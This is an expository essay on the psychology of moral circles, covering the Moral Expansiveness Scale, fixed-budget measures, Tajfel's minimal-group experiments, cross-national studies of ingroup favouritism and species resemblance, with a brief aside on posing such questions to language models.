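# Moral circles: how people decide which beings matter, and whether AI models count humans among them

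## What a moral circle is and how it is measured

A person's moral circle is the set of beings that the person thinks matter morally for their own sake. Nearly everyone includes family and friends. Most people also include other humans to varying degrees, many include dogs and dolphins, and some would include forests or rivers. Psychologists have measured how large these circles are, which features of a being lead people to include it, and how much the answers depend on who is judging.

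The idea of a moral circle rests on moral standing. A being has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, so that harming it is wrong because of what the harm does to that being. A car has no moral standing, because scratching it is wrong only if it wrongs the owner. Some people think of a neighbour's dog in the same way, and they can condemn anyone who kicks it without granting the dog moral standing. So a person's disapproval of a harm is not by itself evidence that they grant the victim moral standing.

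Philosophers call a being that others can wrong a moral patient, and a being that can do wrong a moral agent. A healthy adult human is both, while a newborn is only a moral patient. Psychologists mostly study how people decide which beings are moral patients, and leave open which ones really are. Each decision has a judge, who grants or denies moral standing, and a target, the being judged. A cue is any feature of the target that raises or lowers the standing the judge grants. If an aquarium visitor watches an octopus open a jar and afterwards thinks it wrong to eat octopus, the visitor is the judge, the octopus is the target, and its apparent cleverness is the cue.

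### The image of the circle

Hierocles, a Stoic philosopher of the second century, pictured each person at the centre of concentric rings, with close kin nearest and the whole human race outermost. Duty was strongest towards the innermost ring, but he advised people to draw the outer rings inward and treat those in them as closer than they were. In *History of European Morals* (1869), the Irish historian William Lecky used the picture to claim that benevolence began in the family and widened over time to class, nation, humanity and finally animals.

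The philosopher Peter Singer turned the claim into an argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He held that the only defensible place for the circle to stop is where it includes everyone whose welfare our actions can affect (quoted in *Moral circles*, MichaelA's 2020 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum). He thought reason drove the circle's growth, because people who reason impartially come to see that their own interests count no more than anyone else's. Marshall and colleagues (2025) note a reaction against this conclusion by people who want to encourage narrower concern and who appeal to the old theological idea of *ordo amoris*, a proper order of love.

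Critics also dispute the history, pointing out that gods and ancestors once had a place in many people's circles and that some animals have lost the protection religion gave them. Researchers can use a questionnaire to find out where a particular person draws the line now, but not to settle this dispute or the moral one.

### From in-or-out questions to degrees

Early studies gave people a list of beings and had them either circle those inside their moral circle or cross out those outside it. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that the size of the circle depends on how the question is asked. The psychologist Simon Laham found in 2009 that people who decide whom to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide whom to include, presumably because both groups leave borderline cases unmarked. In a later experiment,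 he had some people name three members of their circle and others fifteen. Those who named three, the easier task, then reported larger circles. People also show wider concern after comparing animals with humans than after comparing humans with animals.

David Pizarro and two colleagues had raised a simpler problem in 2006. Asking only whether someone is inside or outside the moral circle misses differences in how people treat those inside it. A person's mother and a stranger on another continent are both inside, but hardly anyone treats them alike.

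A graded question measures how much moral concern a judge grants each target, but not why one target gets less than another. MichaelA separates three possible reasons. The judge may believe that a cow's welfare can rise higher and fall lower than an ant's. Or the judge may think that the same amount of welfare counts for less in some beings, such as people not yet born. Or the judge may be unsure, and give a digital mind a 25% chance of mattering at all.

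### The Moral Expansiveness Scale

In *Moral expansiveness*, Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016) set out to measure both how many kinds of being a person cares about (breadth) and how much the person cares about them (depth). They call the combination moral expansiveness and measure it with their Moral Expansiveness Scale.

A respondent reads a short explanation of moral circles and then places each of 30 entities at one of four levels. The inner circle (3 points) is for those who deserve the highest concern and whose welfare the respondent feels obliged to ensure. The outer circle (2 points) is for those who deserve moderate concern, with a much weaker sense of obligation. The fringes (1 point) are for those who deserve minimal concern and for whose treatment the respondent has no personal responsibility. The rest go outside the moral boundary (0 points), where concern would be "extreme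 or nonsensical", in the scale's wording. The respondent's score is the sum of these points, from 0 to 90.

The levels combine moral standing and personal responsibility, so the scale cannot record an answer that separates them. For example, someone might believe that a child in a distant country has the same moral standing as their own child, but feel no personal responsibility for how the distant child is treated.

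The entities come from ten categories, with three in each. The researchers had also tried a category of objects, such as rocks, but dropped it because most respondents struggled to think about the moral standing of objects. Their first study had 117 American respondents after exclusions. The table gives the average for each category, out of 9.

| Category | Entities | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | parent (later "family member"), friend (later "close friend"), partner or spouse | 8.90 |
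| In-group | American citizen, somebody from the neighbourhood, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered people | US President, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
| Stigmatized people | gay person, person with an intellectual disability, refugee | 5.35 |
| Out-group | foreign citizen, member of the opposing party, somebody of a different religion | 4.52 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
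| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

An in-group is a group that the judge counts as its own, and an out-group is any other. The average total was 44.21, about half the maximum, with a standard deviation of 12.30. Humans ranked above everything else, except for villains, who ranked last, below rose bushes. The researchers excluded respondents who put villains above their family or in-group, because they judged that these respondents were not engaging with the task. This explains a little of the villains' low position, but the rule did not cover the comparison between murderers and apple trees, where murderers scored far lower.

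The scale's Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as the items rise and fall together, was .92. That is high, but a 30-item scale can reach that value even if its items measure several different things, and the correlations between the categories are uneven. People who cared more about chimpanzees and cows also tended to care more about fish and bees (r = .81), but concern for human out-groups was almost unrelated to concern for the environment (r = .15).

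Researchers tested whether the score predicts what a person would do, mostly with hypothetical choices. In one, a ruthless dictator is about to wipe out a group and will spare it if one person from his own country volunteers to die instead. Respondents said how many of the group would have to be facing death before they would volunteer, on a ten-step scale from "1-10" to "I would never sacrifice myself". They answered for eight targets, including people from their home town, prisoners, chimpanzees, ants and redwood trees. Among 289 respondents, the correlation between the score and overall willingness was .25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between people. The score still added a little predictive power after the researchers controlled for seventeen other predictors, including empathy and identification with all humanity. The instructions for the scale that produces the score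 had mentioned sacrifice, which might have inflated the correlation. The researchers removed the word for later studies, and the correlation was similar, at .27 and .23 in two samples of around 90 people each.

Only the last study tested behavior. Australian psychology students filled in the scale and could then, for no extra course credit, write something in support of a campaign to make a chimpanzee called Tommy a legal person. Among the 89 students in the analysis, each additional point on the scale went with 6% higher odds of writing, so a ten-point difference would correspond to about 1.8 times the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the one-point odds ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.11, which is consistent with anything from no association to a substantial one. The 2018 review lists this result as volunteering, though it involved only typing a few lines at the end of a laboratory session.

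### The short form

Because placing thirty entities takes time, *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) cut the list to ten by keeping the one entity in each category that best tracked the category as a whole: a family member, a citizen of the respondent's country, somebody with different religious beliefs, a charity or aid worker, a person with an intellectual disability, a murderer, a dolphin, a fish, an old-growth forest and an apple tree. Totals therefore run from 0 to 30. Alpha was .84, compared with .94 for the full scale in the same sample. The two versions correlated at .984, but this figure is inflated because the same ten answers went into both totals.

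In a further sample of 518 Americans, some took the full scale and some the short form. A family member averaged 2.98 out of 3 and a murderer 0.71, and most of the ranking between them matched earlier results. On the full scale, however, the environment ranked slightly above high-sentience animals, whereas in 2016 it had ranked below them. On the short form, the person with an intellectual disability ranked above the fellow citizen, although on the full scale marginalized people as a category, which also includes refugees, ranked below the in-group. Because the short form has only one entity per category, the choice of entity matters a good deal. This probably also explains why the full scale correlated modestly with political conservatism in this sample but the short form, which leaves out refugees, terrorists and national leaders, did not.

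The same researchers had 307 people take the short form twice, five weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at .61, which is only moderate stability. Some of the difference will be noise, but some may be real, since a change in framing easily shifted people's circles in the earlier experiments.

### Two people with the same score

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, fill in the full scale. Ana puts every human who is not a villain in the inner circle and everything else outside, so she has 15 entities at 3 points each, or 45. Ben puts his family and friends in the inner circle with the chimpanzee, the dolphin and the cow, for 18 points. He puts the chicken, the fish, the bee, the reef, the forest and the Grand Canyon in the outer circle, for another 12. The other twelve non-villainous humans and the three plants go on the fringes, for 15 more, and the villains go outside, so Ben also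 scores 45.

Both score slightly above the American average, and a researcher who had only the totals would call them equally expansive. But if a rescue boat had room for only a refugee or a cow, Ana would take the refugee, and Ben, if he acted on his ratings, would take the cow. The short form does not distinguish them either, since each would score 15 out of 30. The totals also do not distinguish breadth from depth. A third person who put half the entities in the outer circle and the other half on the fringes would also score 45, with none in the inner circle.

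As MichaelA argues, moral circles differ in shape as well as size. One person might care about all animals alive today but hardly at all about future generations, while another might care about humans in every century but no other species. The scale could not fully capture this difference even if it scored each category separately, because its list does not include future people.

### Free ratings and fixed budgets

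On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, respondents can show concern for as many beings as they like. If Ana moves the fish to her outer circle, her total rises by 2 and her family's ratings stay the same. Other researchers limit how much concern respondents can give in total. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) had participants divide a fixed number of "moral units" among 16 rings, from immediate family through all people on all continents and all mammals to all things in existence. They multiplied the units in each ring by the ring's number and added up the products, so a larger sum meant a wider circle.

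A fixed budget forces a trade-off by arithmetic. Suppose a judge has 100 points and raises the share for animals from 5 to 15. The other shares must fall by 10 between them, whatever the judge feels about those targets. Across a whole sample, the same constraint pushes correlations below zero. Let there be *k* categories whose points vary equally, with variance σ², and let ρ be the average correlation between two of them. The total is the same for everyone, so its variance is zero:

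*k*σ² + *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ² = 0, and therefore ρ = −1/(*k* − 1).

If people divided a fixed budget among ten categories at random, the amounts given to any two categories would correlate at about −.11, because giving more to one leaves less for the others. So if a fixed-budget study finds that people who give more to strangers give less to their family, that alone does not show that caring about strangers weakens family feeling.

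To address this problem, Waytz and colleagues repeated the task on a new sample with unlimited units. Conservatives still tended to give humans a larger share, but the tendency was weaker (r = .14, against .32 with the fixed number), and neither the total given to humans nor the total given to nonhumans was significantly related to politics. Law, Bae and colleagues (2026) gave the same 899 people both kinds of task in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*. According to *Viral heatmap meme gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026), trade-offs between close and distant targets appeared when participants had to divide 100 points, but not in their free ratings. Family and friends came first under both methods. In a separate national sample of 1,000, people who rated human out-groups highly tended to rate their relatives highly too.

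Free ratings are also limited, however, because they can miss differences in how much people care about those closest to them. In the 2016 study, family and friends averaged 8.90 out of 9, with a standard deviation of only 0.40, so almost everyone was at the top of the scale. A woman who would give up everything for her sister and a woman who would give up a fair amount would both choose "inner circle". If either came to care slightly less about her sister as she grew more concerned about strangers, her answer would probably not change. The lack of a trade-off in free ratings is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

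Free ratings are better for finding out whether a person thinks a being matters at all, while a budget is better for finding out what the person would put first when money or time is short. Graham and colleagues (2017) suggest that most people share two intuitions, that close others deserve more care than strangers and that concern should reach as far as it can. Respondents can express both on a free scale, but they have to trade one off against the other when they divide a budget.

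A rescue dilemma is the extreme case, with only one rescue to allocate. The judge chooses between, for instance, one human and some number of dogs, and a researcher can vary the number to look for the point at which the judge switches. That point gives an exchange rate between humans and dogs, which no rating provides. But the choice shows only which the judge would save first. Someone who carries a child out of a fire before the dog has not denied that the dog has moral standing, and may well go back for it.

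In a donation task, people give money to a cause, and when the money is real, they give up money of their own. In the 2016 study, respondents only imagined that they had inherited a large sum, and rated how likely they would be to give part of it to causes such as chimpanzee habitats or bluefin tuna. These ratings correlated with the scale at .35. The correlation was .25 for an imagined kidney donation to various people, including a convicted murderer.

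### Stated concern and conduct

Nearly all of this evidence is about what people say. Even the 100-point task is hypothetical, as Law and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody loses anything by assigning a point. A person can place cows in the outer circle and still eat beef. Someone who opposes factory farming has to accept higher food prices, but someone filling in a questionnaire does not. The desire to look good seems to explain little of the variation in scores, since scores on the short form had a correlation of only .09 with a general tendency to give socially approved answers. However, even a sincere answer can be a poor guide to behaviour. Law, habit and the fear of gossip also lead people to treat well many beings to which they grant no moral standing, perhaps including a neighbour's dog.

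Researchers now also put these questions to language models, the AI systems behind current chatbots and AI agents. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from a vast body of mostly human writing, which includes a great deal about whom people love, eat and fight. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves as an assistant, for example by rewarding the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. The character the model presents in its answers, such as a helpful assistant, is called its persona, and the same model can present a different one when a user asks. If a model places a cow in the outer circle, that placement shows only the concern its persona states. As with the diner, the model may act differently when it works as an agent.

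## Shared group membership

On the Moral Expansiveness Scale, American respondents showed more concern for their in-group than for human out-groups. That gap could have many causes, since a co-worker is usually more familiar than a foreign citizen, probably lives more like the respondent, and is more likely to return a favour. To test whether group membership matters by itself, researchers need groups whose members share nothing else.

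### Groups made from dots and paintings

Psychologists call a group with an arbitrary basis and no history, contact or shared interest a minimal group. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel created such groups among schoolboys in Bristol and described the experiments in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, a 1970 article for Scientific American. In the first, 64 boys aged 14 and 15 estimated how many dots had flashed on a screen. An experimenter then told each boy privately that he belonged with the "overestimators" or the "underestimators", though the experimenters had assigned the boys at random. The boys knew each other from school, but none of them knew who else was in his group.

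Each boy then sat alone and filled in a booklet of allocation matrices, which are grids with two rows of numbers. Each column was one way of dividing points between two other boys, identified only by code number and group. A boy never gave points to himself, as the textbook publisher Lumen Learning notes. At the end, the experimenters paid each boy what the others had given him, at a tenth of a penny per point.

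When both recipients belonged to the same group, whether the boy's own or the other, the boys mostly chose columns close to an equal split. When one recipient came from each group, most boys gave more to the member of their own group.

In a second experiment, Tajfel told 48 boys that he had grouped them by whether they preferred paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky, but he again assigned them at random. He also designed new matrices, because the earlier ones could not show whether boys who favored their own group wanted it to get as many points as possible or to get more than the other group.

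### One matrix worked through

One of the new matrices had thirteen columns. Across them, the points for the in-group member rose from 7 to 19 in steps of one, while the points for the out-group member rose from 1 to 25 in steps of two. The table shows five of the columns.

| Column | In-group member | Out-group member | Total | In-group lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 8 | +6 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 | 17 | +3 |
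| 7 | 13 | 13 | 26 | 0 |
| 10 | 16 | 19 | 35 | −3 |
| 13 | 19 | 25 | 44 | −6 |

A boy who wants fairness picks column 7. One who wants the experimenters to pay out as much as possible picks column 13. A boy who cares only about how much his own group gets also picks column 13, because it gives his group's member 19 points, the most available. Only a boy who wants his group to have the largest possible lead has a reason to pick column 1, which gives the other group's member 24 fewer points than column 13 and his own group's member 12 fewer.

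In this matrix, column 13 gives both the highest total and the most points to the in-group member, so people who choose it could be aiming for either. Another matrix separated the two aims by running the in-group row from 19 down to 7. Column 1 then gives 19 to the in-group member and 1 to the other, which is both the most the in-group member can get and the widest gap in the in-group's favour. Column 13 gives 7 and 25, which is the highest total. Column 7 is still the fair choice.

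Few people choose purely on one aim, so researchers measure how strongly each aim attracts them. They present the same matrix twice, swapping which recipient gets which row. If the in-group member in the table receives the lower row instead, column 13 gives him 25 points and the other boy 19. That column then has the highest total, the most points for the in-group and the widest gap in its favour. A boy who cares only about totals, or only about his own group's points, will therefore choose column 13 both times. If he instead chooses column 7 in the first version and column 11 in the second, the four-column difference measures how strongly he is drawn to widening the gap, relative to the other two aims.

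Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the full results in 1971. In the second series, the total paid to both recipients had no significant effect on the boys' choices, but the amount paid to their own group did. The difference between the two groups' payments had the clearest effect. Tajfel and colleagues wrote that the boys tried to achieve a maximum difference "even at the price of sacrificing other 'objective' advantages". This result made the experiments famous, but it describes a tendency across many choices. Fairness also strongly influenced the boys, and a typical choice was a compromise that put their own group moderately ahead.

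### Identity or expected reciprocity

In an influential earlier account, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif traced hostility between groups to real competition. He had run summer camps in which teams of boys competed for prizes that only one team could win. Tajfel and Turner (1979) argued that such competition is often sufficient for discrimination but not necessary, since the Bristol boys had nothing to compete for. Their alternative, social identity theory, holds that people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to and want that part to be positive. Because people can judge a group only by comparing it with others, they try to make their own come out better. The theory explains why a boy might give up points for his own group to widen its lead over the other group.

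The theory also predicts that discriminating makes people feel better about themselves. In an experiment by Lemyre and Smith (1985), participants given the chance to discriminate between minimal groups ended up with higher self-esteem than participants who were put into groups but not given that chance. Further conditions showed that simply finishing a task did not have the same effect. The researchers suggested that being put in a group might itself threaten self-esteem, and that discriminating repaired it. If so, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the theory's usual version, in which people discriminate to raise their self-esteem above its ordinary level.

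The Japanese psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues offered a different explanation, which they called bounded generalized reciprocity. People expect favours to circulate within a group. Someone who helps one member can expect help later from another, and someone with a reputation for not helping may get none. The reciprocity is "generalized" because the return need not come from the person helped, and "bounded" because it applies only within the group. The Bristol boys could not pay themselves, so each depended on what the others gave him. A boy who assumed that his own group would favour him had a reason to favour its other members too.

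The two explanations make different predictions when a participant's earnings no longer depend on other people. In 1993 David Karp, Yamagishi and two colleagues ran a minimal-group experiment in which some participants received a fixed payment whatever anyone else chose. Social identity theory predicts that these participants would favour their own group, since they still belonged to it and could give it an advantage over the other group, but they did not favour it.

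Another test removes common knowledge of membership. Suppose Mai and Ken both belong to the Klee group. Under common knowledge, each knows the other's group and knows that the other knows it. Under unilateral knowledge, Mai knows that Ken is a Klee member, but Ken will never learn that she is. Ken matters as much to Mai's social identity as before, but how she treats him cannot affect her reputation in the group. Yamagishi and Nobuhiro Mifune (2008) tested this with a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. Participants favoured the in-group under common knowledge but not under unilateral knowledge.

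In *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014), Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 experiments and found a smaller difference in the same direction, with stronger favouritism when group membership was common knowledge. Favouritism was also stronger when each player's earnings depended on the other's choice, and when players chose at the same time rather than in turn, perhaps because someone who has already seen a partner's move has less need to guess it from the partner's group. But slight favouritism remained even in dictator games, where the recipient makes no choice. Expected reciprocity therefore seems to explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it.

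A recent study challenges both theories. In the classic procedure, a boy who hears that another boy is also an overestimator learns both that they share a group and that they gave similar answers. In *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, Eliane Deschrijver and Richard Ramsey (2025) removed the group but kept the similarity. Participants learned only whether another person had made the same dot estimate, preferred the same painting or got the same coin-flip result. In seven preregistered experiments with over 1,400 people, they still divided money unequally, and in the three that used a simpler task they gave 43.1% more to people who matched them. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, cautions that this does not make groups unimportant, and the samples he describes were all British and online. Participants might also have thought of everyone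 whose coin came up heads as a group. Still, the results suggest that some of what researchers have attributed to group membership is a response to similarity of any kind.

In a 2023 analysis of how groups form, De Dreu and colleagues question the order of events in social identity theory. They argue that identifying with a group is more likely a consequence of cooperation than its cause. On this view, people come to feel part of a group because its members have been helping one another.

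Which explanation is right also affects what the experiments can show about moral standing. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, a 2015 review of research with economic games, distinguishes caring more about the welfare of in-group members from expecting them to behave better. If Mai gives Ken more because she expects Klee members to look after one another, she may still think that harm to a Kandinsky member matters just as much, and her generosity might change if her expectations did. Her favouritism would bear on moral standing only if it came from caring more about the welfare of Klee members, and the slight favouritism in dictator games is the better evidence of that.

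### How large the effect is

Balliet and colleagues describe the average effect in their 212 experiments as small to medium. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) report in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* that the average effect was *d* = 0.27 in experiments where the same people dealt with both groups. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary.

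Romano and colleagues studied nations, which are groups with a history, and recruited 18,411 people in 42 of them. Each participant played a prisoner's dilemma twelve times, each time with a new partner. They started with 10 units, each worth two and a half minutes' pay at their country's average wage, and could give any number to the partner, who had the same choice. Each unit given doubled in value. If both players gave everything, each would finish with 20 units, compared with 10 if both gave nothing, but each would earn more by giving nothing whatever the partner did. The partner was a compatriot in a third of the decisions, someone from another nation in a third, and a person of unstated nationality in the rest.

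People gave about 41% of their units on average. They gave more to compatriots than to the others in all 42 nations, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. The overall effect was *d* = 0.22, ranging from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela. If gifts followed a bell curve, an effect of this size would mean that a randomly chosen gift to a compatriot was larger than a randomly chosen gift to someone else about 56% of the time. The bias varied far more between individuals within a nation (standard deviation 1.25) than between nations (0.13). The rule of law, religiosity and exposure to disease did not predict where it would be larger.

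Most of these decisions were hypothetical, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers randomly chose some participants to play for real money. The bias was about the same with real money (*p* = .74 for the difference).

They also tested whether reputation explains the bias by telling participants that they would publish half of the decisions online. People gave more in public, but they gave more to everyone, and the preference for compatriots did not grow. *Parochial trust and cooperation across 17 societies* (Romano, Balliet and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern from an earlier trust game by the same group. Both results count against Yamagishi's explanation, but the later one is only moderate evidence. Its participants appeared online under nicknames of two letters and two numbers that nobody could have linked to them, so they had no real reputation at stake. These participants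 also expected compatriots to give more than others would, and those expectations were associated with larger gifts to compatriots, which fits his explanation well.

Even artificial groups can produce larger effects. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, assigned 1,850 people to groups based on a colour-identification task. Participants then repeatedly chose between keeping more money and giving up a little so that another player would gain much more. The odds of the generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other player belonged to the same group. For example, someone who was generous to the out-group 22% of the time would be generous to the in-group about 56% of the time. But before making these choices, each participant had competed against an out-group member for a bonus, which the researchers included to make the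 groups matter more. The groups were therefore no longer minimal in Tajfel's sense, and the high figure may partly reflect the rivalry.

### Neglect or attack

A boy who favors his own group might be trying to help it or to hurt the other group. In a 1999 article, the psychologist Marilynn Brewer argued that researchers had too often treated these two motives as the same. She held that attachment to an in-group does not require hostility to anyone else, and that much discrimination consists of extra help for insiders, which neglects outsiders without attacking them.

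Tajfel's matrices cannot show whether people are favouring insiders or penalising outsiders, because each column sets both payments at once. A comparison with strangers can help. Suppose a participant gives 5 units to a compatriot, 4 to a stranger of unknown nationality and 4 to a foreigner. The participant is favouring the compatriot and treating the foreigner like anyone else. If the gifts are 5, 5 and 4 instead, the participant is penalising the foreigner. Romano and colleagues found a pattern closer to the first, and Balliet and colleagues also concluded that favouring insiders explained the discrimination in their experiments. But the worst that participants in the 42-nation study could do to a foreigner was give nothing, and Romano and colleagues acknowledge that such a game is poorly suited to detecting a wish to harm.

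Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv (2008) designed a game that offers help and harm as separate options. Two groups of three play, and each player has ten tokens worth 2 units apiece. Players can keep each token or put it in one of two pools. The first pool pays 1 unit to each member of the player's own group, including the player, who therefore loses 1 unit by contributing. The second pays the same but also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group, so a player who is willing to help the in-group can harm the out-group at no extra cost. Players contributed almost exclusively to the first pool. When group members could talk to each other before playing, they contributed more to their own group but did not become more willing to harm the other.

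This is better evidence about moral standing than a points matrix. Players who could have hurt the out-group at no extra cost chose not to, as one would expect if they thought harm to its members mattered at least a little. They might also have worried about how they would look to the experimenter.

This restraint has limits. Ori Weisel and Robert Böhm (2015) had football fans and supporters of political parties play versions of the same game. Participants were generally reluctant to harm the out-group, even a rival one, but they were less reluctant when the groups differed over morality. Stronger enmity did make people less willing to help the other side. People may also be more willing to hurt someone who has done something wrong if that person belongs to an out-group. In an experiment by Loustau, Glassman and colleagues (2024), participants responded to players who had divided resources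 between people. Participants who could cut a player's bonus cut it more for out-group members than for in-group members, while those who could only refuse to deal with the player again refused both groups equally.

A kind disposition does not guarantee impartiality. In the 20-country study, participants who were generally more generous also discriminated more, though the pattern was reversed in a few countries. Part of the reason may be that someone who gives nothing to anybody cannot favour anyone. To study this more closely, researchers now want to score generosity and group bias separately. The Max Planck Institute's *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025) describes a new instrument for this, which its developers tried out on over 1,100 people, including football fans and party supporters.

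Neglect doesn't require hatred, but it isn't always less harmful than hostility. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup point to the Covid-19 pandemic, when wealthy nations secured vaccines for their own populations first and poorer countries had to wait.

### Moving the boundary

If people favour whoever counts as "us", changing who counts should change whom they help. Mark Levine and three colleagues (2005) tested this on Manchester United supporters at an English university. Each supporter answered questions about his team and then walked alone to another building. On the way he saw a jogger, played by an actor, slip, fall and clutch his ankle, groaning. The jogger wore a Manchester United shirt, a shirt of the rival club Liverpool or a plain shirt.

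In a second experiment, again with Manchester United fans, the researchers changed only the beginning. They told the fans that the study was about football fans in general and asked what they had in common with other fans. The counts show how many stopped to help.

| Jogger's shirt | After thinking about Manchester United | After thinking about football fans |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
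| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

In the first experiment, the rival fan was helped about as often as the man in the plain shirt, which again looks more like neglect than attack. In the second, he was helped almost as often as a fellow supporter. The man in the plain shirt was still outside the group, so widening the boundary did not extend help to everyone.

The samples were tiny, however. The difference between 12 of 13 and 3 of 10 is hard to attribute to chance (*p* = .006 on a two-sided Fisher's exact test). But the evidence that the boundary moved is the rise from 3 to 7 of 10 for the Liverpool shirt, which could easily be chance (*p* = .18), so that idea needs support from other evidence.

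Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues developed the common in-group identity model, which holds that people who come to think of two groups as one larger group will extend to former outsiders the favouritism they already show their own. In a 1989 experiment, the researchers formed groups of three and then brought pairs of groups together. They used seating, names and instructions to lead participants to see themselves as one group of six, two groups of three, or six separate individuals. Participants who saw themselves as one group or as individuals showed less bias than those who saw themselves as two groups. Those in the single group liked the former outsiders more, whereas the individuals liked their former companions less, which does little to widen moral circles.

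People can also resist a larger shared identity. Matthew Hornsey and Michael Hogg (2000) studied science and humanities students at one university and found that stressing only their shared university identity increased bias between them, while stressing both their university and their field of study reduced it. People who fear losing a distinctive group may defend it more strongly, so acknowledging the smaller group within the larger one can reduce bias more than trying to dissolve it.

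People also differ in how far they extend "us" without prompting. *Moderating role of age in the relationship between ingroup range and intention*, a study of willingness to help during the pandemic, notes that people in collectivist cultures often identify with stable groups such as family and tribe, while people in individualist ones also include co-workers and fellow club members. In a 25-nation experiment that psychologists at the University of Cologne reported in 2025, people valued foreigners' outcomes more when they saw the foreigners' cultures as similar to their own. Out-groups can therefore be nearer or further away, much like the rings in Hierocles' picture.

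Sam McFarland, Matthew Webb and Derek Brown (2012) asked whether some people already count all of humanity as their in-group. Their scale has nine questions, such as how close respondents feel to people in their community, to Americans and to people all over the world. Because some people report closeness to everyone, the researchers could adjust the score for all humanity for the scores for the other two groups. People with higher scores cared more about human rights, valued the lives of Americans and foreigners more equally, and were more willing to give to international relief. Members of two humanitarian organizations scored higher than the general public. These are correlations, so giving to relief may make people feel closer to humanity, rather than the reverse.

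*Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism* (2023) studied the question using economic games in six societies. It measured global consciousness by combining identification with all humanity and related attitudes. People who scored high gave more in a dictator game, cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma, and distinguished less between compatriots and foreigners. The connection therefore appears in behavior as well as in questionnaire answers. But a person who identifies with all of humanity may still draw a firm line between humans and other beings, a preference that researchers have studied separately.

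### Artificial settings and narrow samples

The minimal-group procedure isolates group membership by removing almost everything else that people normally consider. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how social psychology depicts human nature, points out that participants cannot divide money by merit, need or past favours, because they know only each recipient's number and group. They may also use the group because they guess that the experimenter wants them to. Outside the laboratory, people have more information, and norms against open partiality restrain them. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much people discriminate in daily life, but good evidence that an arbitrary label can be enough to make people discriminate when they have little else to go on. The possibility that participants were just trying to please the experimenter is harder to dismiss, although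 Romano and colleagues argue that this would have led to less bias when real money was at stake, and the bias did not shrink.

The labels also carry some meaning of their own. Hong and Ratner (2021) found that participants pictured the faces of in-group members more favourably than those of out-group members, as expected, but also pictured overestimators and underestimators differently. Some participants apparently thought that overestimating dots said something about a person's character. Assigning the labels at random prevents this from creating a bias towards one's own group on average, but a given group can still benefit or suffer from its name.

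Pechar and Kranton (2016) observe in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination* that most participants have been white, middle-class Westerners, many of them students. In their review, discrimination reliably grew when experimenters made the groups more prominent or reminded participants of loyalty and competition, and it shrank when they stressed equality. Findings conflicted on whether high-status groups discriminate more than low-status ones. In *Minimal Group Effect*, Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas judge the basic effect relatively reliable but report that a direct 2014 comparison found a weaker bias in Japan than in the United States.

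Some laboratories have had trouble reproducing this bias toward one's own group. Norbert Kerr, Michael Hogg and colleagues (2018) looked for hidden conditions on which it depends in an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between researchers who disagree. The fixed-payment experiment of 1993 had already identified one likely condition. If participants gain nothing from the other members of their group, the bias can vanish.

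The two large international studies also had different results on culture. Romano and colleagues found that national favouritism varied little between countries and was unrelated to how effective the government was. Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup found that favouritism towards artificial groups varied widely. It was stronger where government was less effective and, contrary to their prediction, in individualist countries. These results may not conflict, because one study used nationality and the other used newly made groups after a competition. But it is then unclear whether people favour a minimal group and their nation because of the same bias.

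In *Large-scale cross-societal examination of real- and minimal-group biases*, Yang, Schulz and colleagues (2024) proposed to test this with more than 200 people in each of more than 50 nations. They planned to compare each person's bias towards a minimal group with the same person's bias towards a first cousin and towards a compatriot. If the three biases were unrelated, a preference for fellow overestimators would be weak evidence of loyalty to family or country, and the same caution would apply to the minimal-group tests that researchers have begun to run on AI agents.

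## Likeness to humans and species membership

Because humans resemble each other more than they resemble any other living thing, a judge who favours beings that are like humans will usually make the same choices as one who favours members of the human species. Their choices may differ when a being is like humans but belongs to another species. A chimpanzee has hands and an expressive face, and an intelligent extraterrestrial might think and feel much as humans do. Researchers have used photographs to study resemblance and hypothetical cases to test whether species matters by itself.

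### Evolutionary distance

Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019), in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, surveyed 3,500 people online using photographs of 52 species, including sharks, ticks, fungi and oak trees. Each person saw 22 random pairs and answered the same question about each. Some chose the organism whose feelings or emotions they felt better able to understand, which the researchers called empathy. Others chose the one whose life they would spare first if both were in danger of death, which they called compassion.

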